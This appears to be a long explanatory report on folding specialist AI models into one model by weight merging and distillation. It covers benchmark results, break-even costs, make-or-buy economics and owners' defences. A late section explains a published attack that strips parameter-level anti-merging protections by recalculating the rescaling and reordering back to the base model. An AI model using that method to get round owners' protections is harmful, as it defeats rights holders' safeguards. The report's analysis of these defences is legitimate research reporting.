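Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Branch and Consolidate* that most earlier studies made the problem too easy. The specialists in those studies had each trained only with reinforcement learning on one domain, which keeps them close enough to the shared model that plain merging can recover most of the gain. Liang and colleagues instead started from a 35-billion-weight model at the video company Kuaishou and used six specialists trained with large-scale supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning.

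They measured how far the specialists had drifted by comparing the 32 tokens that the student considered most likely at each position with the specialist's 32. Depending on the specialist, between 69% and 86% of the tokens were the same. Low overlap makes the teacher's signal harder to use, and the reverse KL suggests why. The push that the loss gives to the student's raw score for token v is

p(v) × [ ln( p(v) / q(v) ) − loss ]

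A negative result makes the token more likely. In the Python example, the push on "range" is 0.5 × (−0.59 − 0.61), or −0.60. If the student instead gives "range" only 0.1% and "len" almost 90%, the loss rises to 2.66, but the push on "range" shrinks to about −0.009, more than 60 times weaker. The student learns more slowly even though it is further from the right answer, because the loss gives little weight to tokens the student rates as unlikely. Merging restores some probability to the tokens the specialists rate as likely, and in Liang and colleagues' experiment it raised the overlap by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points.

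Neither merging nor distillation worked well alone with these specialists. The table gives each method's average over the six skills and the share of the specialists' average gain that it recovered.

| Method | Average score | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Student before absorption | 70.10 | 0% |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' correct answers | 70.48 | 10.7% |
| Plain averaging | 70.96 | 24.1% |
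| Distillation from the unmerged student | 71.17 | 30.0% |
| TIES | 71.61 | 42.3% |
| Repeated merging during distillation | 72.95 | 79.8% |
| Liang and colleagues' full method | 73.57 | 97.0% |
| Specialists | 73.67 | 100% |

Their method also begins with an equal merge, but changes the distillation in several ways. It trains mostly on prompts that a specialist solves and the original student doesn't. It gives each teacher the same influence, even if one domain has much longer answers. A frozen copy of the merged model acts as an extra teacher to keep the student from drifting. Finally, the developer averages the student with any specialist whose skill it hasn't yet matched, and distils for another 10 updates.

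The percentages look dramatic because the specialists were only 3.57 points better than the student on average. The full method beat TIES by 1.96 points. Retention with TIES was 97.2%, but the student started at 95.2%. Most of the tests are internal to Kuaishou, so outsiders can't check whether two points make a noticeable difference.

On the five public specialists from Kim and colleagues, the full method recovered 97.5% of the gain, only about 3 points more than the 94.1% recovered by repeated merging. The merging figure is higher than the 86.9% that Kim and colleagues reported, mainly because they average the share of the gap closed in each domain, whereas Liang and colleagues average the scores first. Liang and colleagues' formula gives 95.1% when applied to Kim and colleagues' scores.

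### Can linear algebra replace the training?

*Training-Free On-Policy Distillation*, by Yang and colleagues, keeps the goal of matching each specialist but calculates the student's weights directly. It handles one weight matrix at a time. The new matrix should give the same output as the mathematics specialist's matrix on the inputs that arrive while that specialist works, and likewise for the coding specialist. Usually no matrix does both perfectly, so the method finds the one with the smallest total squared error:

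W = W(base) + (τ₁G₁ + τ₂G₂)(G₁ + G₂)⁻¹

Here τ₁ is the first specialist's change to the matrix. G₁ measures how strongly each input, and each pair of inputs together, is active while the first specialist processes its own answers. This solution comes from RegMean, an older merging method that collected the inputs from each task's training data.

For a single weight, G is just the average squared input. Suppose the mathematics specialist changed the weight by +4 and the coding specialist by −4, which cancel to zero in a plain merge. If the average squared input is 9 in mathematics and 1 in coding, the formula gives

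(4 × 9 − 4 × 1) / (9 + 1) = +3.2

so the weight mostly follows the specialist that uses it more. If coding never used that input, mathematics would get its +4 in full. If both used it equally, the result would be zero again, as in plain averaging.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on the two Olmo 3 specialists, which were trained only by reinforcement learning. Each specialist answered 256 training problems from its field. The researchers computed G from the 175 mathematics answers that were correct and complete and the 92 programs that passed all their tests. The table compares the result with task arithmetic at a coefficient of 1. AIME25 is a set of 30 competition problems, and HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are programming tests.

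| Model | MATH-500 | AIME25 | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63.4 | 10.0 | 45.7 | 44.2 |
| Mathematics specialist | 91.8 | 43.3 | 71.3 | 62.4 |
| Coding specialist | 85.6 | 30.0 | 86.0 | 69.3 |
| Task arithmetic | 92.0 | 34.2 | 81.7 | 69.3 |
| Training-free distillation | 90.8 | 38.3 | 84.1 | 67.5 |

The new model closed about 94% of the gap between the base and the specialist in each field, over five mathematics tests and two programming tests. But task arithmetic was almost as good, averaging 69.3 on the four tests in the table against the new model's 70.2. Yang and colleagues report that reinforcement learning had moved most weights by only about one step of the 16-bit number format. Lee and colleagues found that large weight changes predict collapse, so it isn't surprising that these two specialists merge easily.

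Yang and colleagues report that the method's advantage lies in hard problems such as those in AIME25, and attribute it to the choice of answers. Of the mathematics specialist's 256 answers, 19 repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. These made up 7% of the answers but about 23% of the tokens. The model scored 34.2 on AIME25 with them included, the same as task arithmetic, and 40.0 without them. But AIME25 has only 30 problems, and the 95% interval for the gain from keeping only correct, complete answers runs from −1.7 to +13.3 points, so the advantage over task arithmetic could be due to chance.

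The procedure took about 10 GPU-hours for two 7-billion-weight specialists, mostly to generate answers. Task arithmetic skips this work, but testing one model on AIME25 alone took 2.5 to 3 GPU-hours. Ordinary on-policy distillation must generate answers and run the teachers throughout training, so it should take many more GPU-hours. Yang and colleagues didn't train a student that way, so we don't know whether it would have scored higher. They also tried computing G from the merged student's own answers, the kind on-policy distillation uses, but this didn't help.

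### The methods compared

The table gives the share of the gap in average score that each method closed. The shares for Kim and colleagues, Chang and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues are calculated from their reported scores. All the methods were tested on specialists with a common origin.

| Method | Reported compute | Data needed | Access needed | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal merge | Negligible | None | Weights from the same base | 24% (Liang and colleagues), 74% (Chang and colleagues) |
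| Training-free distillation | About 10 GPU-hours for two 7B specialists | 256 problems per skill, preferably with a way to check answers | Weights from the same base | 94% (Yang and colleagues) |
| Distillation from an unmerged student | 50 updates (Chang) | Prompts for every skill | Teachers that can score the student's tokens | 30% (Liang), 39% (Kim), 66% (Chang) |
| Equal merge, then distillation | 50 updates (Chang) | Prompts for every skill | Weights from the same base | 44% (Kim), 91% (Chang) |
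| Repeated merging during distillation | A test after every 25 updates (Kim) | Prompts and validation questions | Weights from the same base | 80% (Liang), 95% (Kim) |
| Liang and colleagues' full method | 174 updates with 256 new prompts each | Prompts that only a specialist solves, and others that the student solves | Weights from the same base | 97% (Liang) |

An update takes more computation with a larger model or longer answers, so the update counts aren't directly comparable. Chang and colleagues used more than 60,000 GPU-hours, including evaluations, on over 150 experiments, an average of roughly 400 each. Their model had about four times as many weights as Yang and colleagues', though only a few billion were active for each token.

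The 94% for training-free distillation comes from specialists that plain task arithmetic also combined well, while the 97% comes from specialists that every simple merge failed to combine. Nobody has yet tested the training-free method on specialists that have drifted that far. If our company downloads a coding model with the right base, it can try a plain merge first and measure how much of the coding gain survives. If too little survives, the merged model is still a good student to distil into, and the company has lost only what it spent on the test.

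## When is absorbing a specialist cheaper than continuing to pay for it?

Absorbing a specialist pays off if the company makes enough calls before the absorbed skill goes stale, that is, before something better or cheaper replaces it. The rule is

calls × (bought price − in-house cost − cost of extra failures) > one-off cost

where everything in the brackets is per call. The absorbed skill usually fails somewhat more often than the specialist, so its extra failures reduce the saving. In this example all the figures are invented, and absorbing the skill costs $3,000.

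| Per call | Same quality as the specialist | 10 more failures in 100 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Bought price | $0.020 | $0.020 |
| In-house cost | $0.005 | $0.005 |
| Extra failures, at $0.10 each | 0 | $0.010 |
| Saving | $0.015 | $0.005 |
| Calls needed to break even | 200,000 | 600,000 |

If each failure cost $0.15 instead of $0.10, those ten extra failures would cancel the saving, and absorbing the specialist wouldn't save money at any number of calls. Failed programs can easily cost more than that. If a programmer costs $60 an hour, a failure that takes one minute to notice and fix costs $1, so 1.5 extra failures per 100 calls would cancel the saving. A gap of ten failures is also realistic. If the specialist succeeds on 80 calls in 100, a model that retains 87.5% of that performance succeeds on 70. The company should therefore measure failures before it compares prices.

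### What a call costs

ChangeRadar's *OpenAI* page, which tracks the company's prices, listed these prices on 25 August 2026. The last column assumes a 2,000-token request and a 500-token answer.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | One call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $5.00 | $30.00 | $0.025 |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | $15.00 | $0.0125 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 | $4.50 | $0.004 |

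The hypothetical price of $0.02 per call is therefore about right for a strong model. But a call to the small model costs less than the half cent assumed for a call in-house. If the small model can do the job, the company should switch to it instead of absorbing the specialist.

The in-house cost depends mostly on how busy the machines are. Thoughtworks, a consultancy that had early access to Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, puts the cost of running it at $0.25 per million output tokens, or about a hundredth of a cent for a 500-token answer. That figure applies to a machine under load. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) gives a rental price of $1.30 an hour for an A100, an older Nvidia chip, or about $950 a month whether or not anyone uses it. At 20,000 calls a month, that is almost 5 cents per call, more than twice the price of a bought call in the example, but at 200,000 calls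 it falls to about half a cent.

If our company already runs its assistant on its own machines, an assistant that has absorbed the coding skill may be able to handle programming requests with their spare capacity. Downloading a coding model and hosting it separately would require memory for a second model.

One published comparison suggests the saving can be large. *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the hedge fund Bridgewater and Thinking Machines Lab trained an open model to sort financial documents the way the fund's investors would. According to The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests*, the tuned model was right 84.7% of the time, against 78.2% for the best commercial model, and cost nearly 14 times less to run. Both companies benefit from a good result, and they designed and ran the test themselves.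 The model learned largely from the investors' judgments, so the case shows how much a tuned model can save but not how well it can copy a specialist model.

### What absorption costs

The final training run is usually a small part of the total cost. Thinking Machines Lab's paid training service, Tinker, trains only LoRA adapters. Huynh, who calculated these prices for July 2026, works for Beam, a chip-rental company that competes with Tinker.

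| Base model | Training tokens | Price of one run |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion weights | 50 million | $22 |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion weights, 3 billion active | 100 million | $118 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion weights, 17 billion active | 50 million | $330 |

He estimates that the smallest run would cost about $4.55 on a rented A100 for a developer who already has working training code. These prices don't include preparing the data or testing the result.

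According to 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), a Chinese news report, Thinking Machines Lab says its model Inkling 2 Small fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight Qwen model without help in 4 hours and 17 minutes, for $426. The lab also says that Inkling wrote the tests, prepared the data, compared several training methods and corrected its own errors, and that the fine-tuned model's prediction error on new data was about 15% lower than the base model's. That figure measures loss, and Dennis and colleagues found that a model with lower loss can still be worse at carrying out a procedure.

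The consultancy Thoughtworks reports training two adapters for Nemotron, one for law and one for healthcare, in a few hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The legal adapter raised accuracy on a test about court rulings from 35% to 77%, and general abilities stayed within 1.5 points of the base model's. Thoughtworks also says that an AI judge preferred the healthcare adapter's answers to the base model's in 60% of comparisons. That figure presumably leaves out ties, because the count it gives is 82 out of 167, or 49%.

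A plain merge costs almost nothing. Lee and colleagues computed their interference score for a 7-billion-weight model in about two minutes on an ordinary processor, and adding the weights together takes less arithmetic than that. Testing costs much more. Yang and colleagues used 2.5 to 3 GPU-hours to test one model on 30 competition problems, which comes to $3 to $4 at $1.30 an hour. Trying ten merge coefficients, as He and colleagues did, would cost $30 to $40 for that test alone, and the company also has to test every old skill it wants to keep. Chang and colleagues distilled five specialists into one student, and their average experiment would cost about $520 at the same hourly rate. Newer chips cost more per hour but finish sooner.

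Absorbing a specialist's weights can also transfer unwanted behaviour, such as agreeing to harmful requests, which tests of the new skill won't reveal.

Data can cost more than all the computation. For the Bridgewater model, outside contractors labelled the documents first, and many of their labels were wrong. The researchers trained a model on these labels and had it label the same documents again. Investors then checked only the documents on which the model and the contractors disagreed. Neither company has said what this cost, but invented figures can give a rough sense of scale. If an expert who costs $60 an hour spends five minutes on each of 1,000 examples, the bill is $5,000, over 200 times the price of the smallest Tinker run.

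Programming examples should cost our company less, because it can check the specialist's past answers automatically, if its contract lets it train on them.

### How soon does the skill go stale?

A falling market price shrinks the saving every month. Suppose the company makes 20,000 calls a month at the prices from the first example, and absorbs the skill at the same quality as the specialist. The table assumes the in-house cost stays the same.

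| Monthly fall in the bought price | Saved after 12 months | Time to recover $3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $3,600 | 10 months |
| 5% | $2,480 | 18 months |
| 10% | $1,670 | never |

If the price falls 10% a month, buying becomes cheaper than running the model in-house after 14 months. By then, the company has saved less than $1,700 in total.

Newer models aren't necessarily cheaper. GPT-5.4 costs 43% more than GPT-5.2, according to Su and colleagues, and GPT-5.5 costs twice as much as GPT-5.4 in the August price list. A buyer's costs fall mainly when a cheaper model becomes good enough for the job, and how often that happens depends on the task. Moving from GPT-5.4 to its mini version, for instance, cuts the price of a call by 70%. Training prices have both risen and fallen. Tinker raised its prices for most training by about 10% in July 2026, but Thinking Machines Lab says in *One Year of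 Tinker* (2026), published in October, that it has since passed on savings through price cuts.

The specialist may also improve. In the example with ten extra failures, if the specialist's next version solves five more calls in 100, the absorbed skill will fail on 15 more calls in 100 than the new version, and the saving will fall to zero.

Absorbed skills go stale faster in some fields than in others. The best commercial model that Su and colleagues tested in February 2026 was right on 77.2% of Bridgewater's tasks, and the best one by late May was right on 78.2%, so a model tuned to the investors' private judgment would have stayed ahead over those months. AI companies work much harder on programming, where anyone can test the results, so an absorbed coding skill probably goes stale sooner.

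Sometimes the provider retires the base model first. OpenAI scheduled seventeen model versions for shutdown on 23 October 2026, including customers' fine-tuned versions of them, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026), a post on a small technology blog. A company that had trained a skill into one of these rented models would lose the skill along with the model. In June 2026, about eight months after opening, Tinker retired all the models it had launched with, including the 235-billion-weight Qwen3 model on which Bridgewater built its document sorter.

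Downloaded weights don't expire in this way. Tinker lets customers export their adapters, so Bridgewater could keep using its model even though Tinker no longer trains that base. But to benefit from a newer base, the company has to absorb the skill again. Thinking Machines Lab added more than 20 base models to Tinker in its first year, so a newer one is often available.

Buyers of a specialist model also have to handle its replacement. *The Next OpenAI API Shutoff* (Digital Matters, 2026) reports that OpenAI will remove GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it launched in February 2026, from its paid API on 1 April 2027. Customers must then adapt their software to another model and retest it, although OpenAI pays to train the successor.

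If the company replaces its base every eight months, it needs 25,000 calls a month to break even at equal quality, or 75,000 if ten more of every 100 calls fail. Later rounds should be cheaper because the company can reuse the training examples and tests. If those account for $2,500 of the $3,000, repeating the absorption costs $500 and breaks even after about 33,000 calls in total at equal quality. The data and tests may therefore be worth more to the company than any one set of trained weights.

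### What the specialist's owner can do

An owner who loses customers to absorption has four main defences, and each blocks a different route.

Withholding the weights is the most reliable way for an owner to make a specialist harder to absorb. Others can then only distill it, or only train on its text if the owner also hides the token probabilities. The owner loses the publicity and outside improvements that open weights can bring.

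**Forbidding customers to train on the outputs** blocks that remaining route, but only by contract. Owners of closed models commonly include this term, but it often bans only training competing products, so our company would have to check whether an assistant for its own staff counts as one. The term is hard to enforce because the owner can see a customer's questions but not what the customer does with the answers. A few million unusual requests might look suspicious, but saving answers during normal use creates no unusual traffic. A large company with lawyers and a reputation to protect will probably comply anyway.

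Licences on published weights have the same weakness. *Disrupting Model Merging* (2025) points out that copied code is easy to trace, but a merge blends several models' weights, which makes it hard to tell what came from where.

An owner can **alter the weights** of a published model to try to make it useless for merging while keeping it working on its own. Many such alterations rely on different weights being able to compute the same function. Suppose a model multiplies its input by 3 and then by 4, which is the same as multiplying by 12. If the owner changes the weights to 30 and 0.4, the model still multiplies by 12. But averaging those weights with another model's 3 and 4 gives 16.5 and 2.2, so the merged model multiplies by 36.3. In a real model, the owner can secretly rescale the attention weights this way and reorder the units in the feed-forward layers.

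Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) show how to undo several of these defences in *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging*. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights very little, so a protected specialist is almost the same as the public base model with its weights rescaled and reordered. An attacker can compare the two models, calculate the rescaling and reordering that best turn the specialist back into the base, and apply them to the specialist. This removes the protection and leaves the fine-tuning largely intact. The table shows accuracy on the protected task after merging by task arithmetic, averaged over eight image tasks.

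| Defence | Merge of the protected model | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | – |
| Params | 5.5 | 66.4 |
| MergeLock | 5.1 | 66.4 |
| MergeBarrier | 29.3 | 60.8 |

The attack restored 90% to 99% of the accuracy an unprotected merge would have had. The attacker didn't need to know which defence the owner had used.

Guo and colleagues then propose their own defence, which pushes the attention weights away from the base model during fine-tuning. They report that it defeats their attack and barely lowers the specialist's accuracy. This fits the finding by Lee and colleagues that specialists far from their base merge badly. But the earlier defences also worked until someone designed an attack for them. *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (2025) proposes a different defence, MergeGuard, which spreads a skill over more of the weights and then shifts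 them so that a merge becomes unstable.

With all of these methods, anyone who has downloaded the protected model can still distil it, because it has to work normally by itself. Altering the weights therefore blocks the cheapest way to absorb the model's skills but leaves a more expensive one open.

**Offering a removable expert**, as in FlexOlmo, gives the owner something to withdraw if the buyer stops paying. This suits owners who want to cooperate, but gives them little protection against an uncooperative buyer. The buyer holds a copy of the expert's weights, so the owner relies on a contract to have them deleted unless a third party runs the model. The buyer could also distil the expert's skill into another part of the model while the expert is in place.

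### What make-or-buy theory adds

Economists have long studied when a firm should make something itself and when it should buy it. In 1937 Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets can coordinate production through prices. He answered that using a market has its own costs, such as finding a supplier, negotiating a contract and enforcing it. A firm does a job itself when organising the work internally costs less than buying it on the market.

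Oliver Williamson later identified three features of a transaction that affect the choice. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) uses them to study how AI agents change decisions about business software, and they also apply to our company:

- **Frequency** is how often the transaction recurs. More calls spread the one-off cost further, as in the break-even rule.
- **Uncertainty** is the difficulty of specifying and checking what the supplier delivers. A contract can set a price per token much more easily than it can define a good program.
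- **Asset specificity** is how far an investment is useful only with one supplier. If the company has spent months writing instructions and tests around one coding model, the owner can raise the price by almost as much as it would cost the company to switch. Economists call this *hold-up*.

The break-even rule leaves out some of these costs. If our company spends $200 a month on checking invoices, renewing contracts and adapting to changes in the coding model, that adds a cent to each of 20,000 calls and raises the saving per call in the first example from 1.5 to 2.5 cents. These figures are also invented.

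Papers that apply the theory to AI reach different conclusions, but the arguments in two of them favour buying. *Going Headless* (2026) argues that customers used to buy complete products because fitting separate parts together was too expensive, and that they will buy the parts separately now that AI agents can do the fitting. *The Headless Firm* (2026) also predicts cheaper market transactions, and adds that knowledge goes out of date faster, which makes it more expensive to keep many capabilities in-house.

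*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) considers the opposite possibility, that AI agents make building so cheap that customers replace paid software with their own. It argues that even then, a vendor can spread its development costs over many customers and provide updates and support. It compares this with open-source software, which is free to obtain, but someone still has to choose, adapt, check and maintain it. The same is true of a coding model downloaded for a merge.

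A price comparison can miss problems of liability and coordination. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) notes that a company may have to defend an AI system's output as its own action, so it matters who is responsible for a mistake. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a warning from the *California Management Review* about an "Illusion of Efficiency", in which a growing number of AI agents fail to coordinate. Coase's question also arises inside a single AI system. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) argues that competing modules have transaction costs too, which limit how many separate modules are worth having.

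These arguments are theoretical, and most of them concern software and services, so applying them to model weights is an extrapolation. AI is lowering the costs of both making and buying, and we can't tell from theory alone which will fall faster.

### Does cheap absorption leave AI agents a reason to trade?

Imagine that the assistant and the coding model are AI agents that buy services from each other on their owners' behalf. If the assistant can absorb the coding skill, it no longer depends on its trading partner. Even if it never does so, the possibility limits what the partner can charge. The highest price the assistant should accept per call is

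in-house cost + cost of extra failures + one-off cost / calls

With 300,000 expected calls and the invented costs from the first example, this gives:

| One-off cost | Extra failures in 100 calls | Highest acceptable price |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | 10 | 2.5 cents |
| $300 | 10 | 1.6 cents |
| $300 | 0 | 0.6 cents |

Suppose a call costs the coding model's owner 1 cent to provide. If absorbing the skill becomes ten times cheaper, the buyer still pays for calls, but at a lower price. The buyer stops only when the absorbed skill is also as good as the original. Cheaper absorption can therefore shift the gains from trade towards the buyer long before it ends the trade.

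Lower prices may later leave fewer good specialists to absorb. *Redrawing the AI Map* summarises the property-rights theory of the firm, which holds that people invest less in an asset if they expect others to capture the returns. An owner who expects customers to copy each new skill therefore has less reason to develop one. The owner could respond by selling a ready-made adapter for a single fee per version. The buyer would pay up to what absorption would otherwise cost, and more if the adapter preserves the skill better.

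Imperfect retention gives the assistant a reason to keep buying some calls. Suppose the absorbed skill fails on 20 programs in 100 and the specialist on 10, and that the assistant can detect failures by running tests. It can then do the work itself first and forward only the failed requests. Each original call saves

$0.020 − $0.005 − 20% × $0.020 = $0.011

so absorption breaks even after about 273,000 calls, with no more failures than the specialist alone would produce. The specialist loses 80% of its sales but keeps the hardest requests, for which it may be able to charge more.

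Customers also keep paying for a specialist that improves quickly, because each new version makes an absorbed copy less useful. The best specialists may also be the hardest to absorb cheaply, because plain merges of heavily trained models often collapse.

Even if the assistant copies a specialist's skill perfectly, the two can still gain from trade when computing power is limited, because of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour the assistant can write 100 programs or translate 200 documents, while its partner can write 80 programs or translate 40 documents. The assistant is better at both. But if they trade one program for one translation, the assistant can get up to 200 programs from an hour of translating instead of 100 from programming, and its partner can get 80 translations from an hour of programming instead of 40 from translating. Both gain as long as each has a fixed amount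 of computing power.

This argument is weaker for AI systems than for people, because the partner's machines could run a copy of the assistant instead. If the assistant's owner can rent those machines, or sell the assistant's weights to the partner, the difference in skill disappears. The trade continues only if computing power is scarce and owners don't sell or share their weights.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. Researchers have measured how much skill a merge retains and which merges collapse, and the prices of training runs and paid calls are public. How AI agents would respond to cheap absorption is still a matter of argument, including whether they would trade less or keep trading at lower prices.
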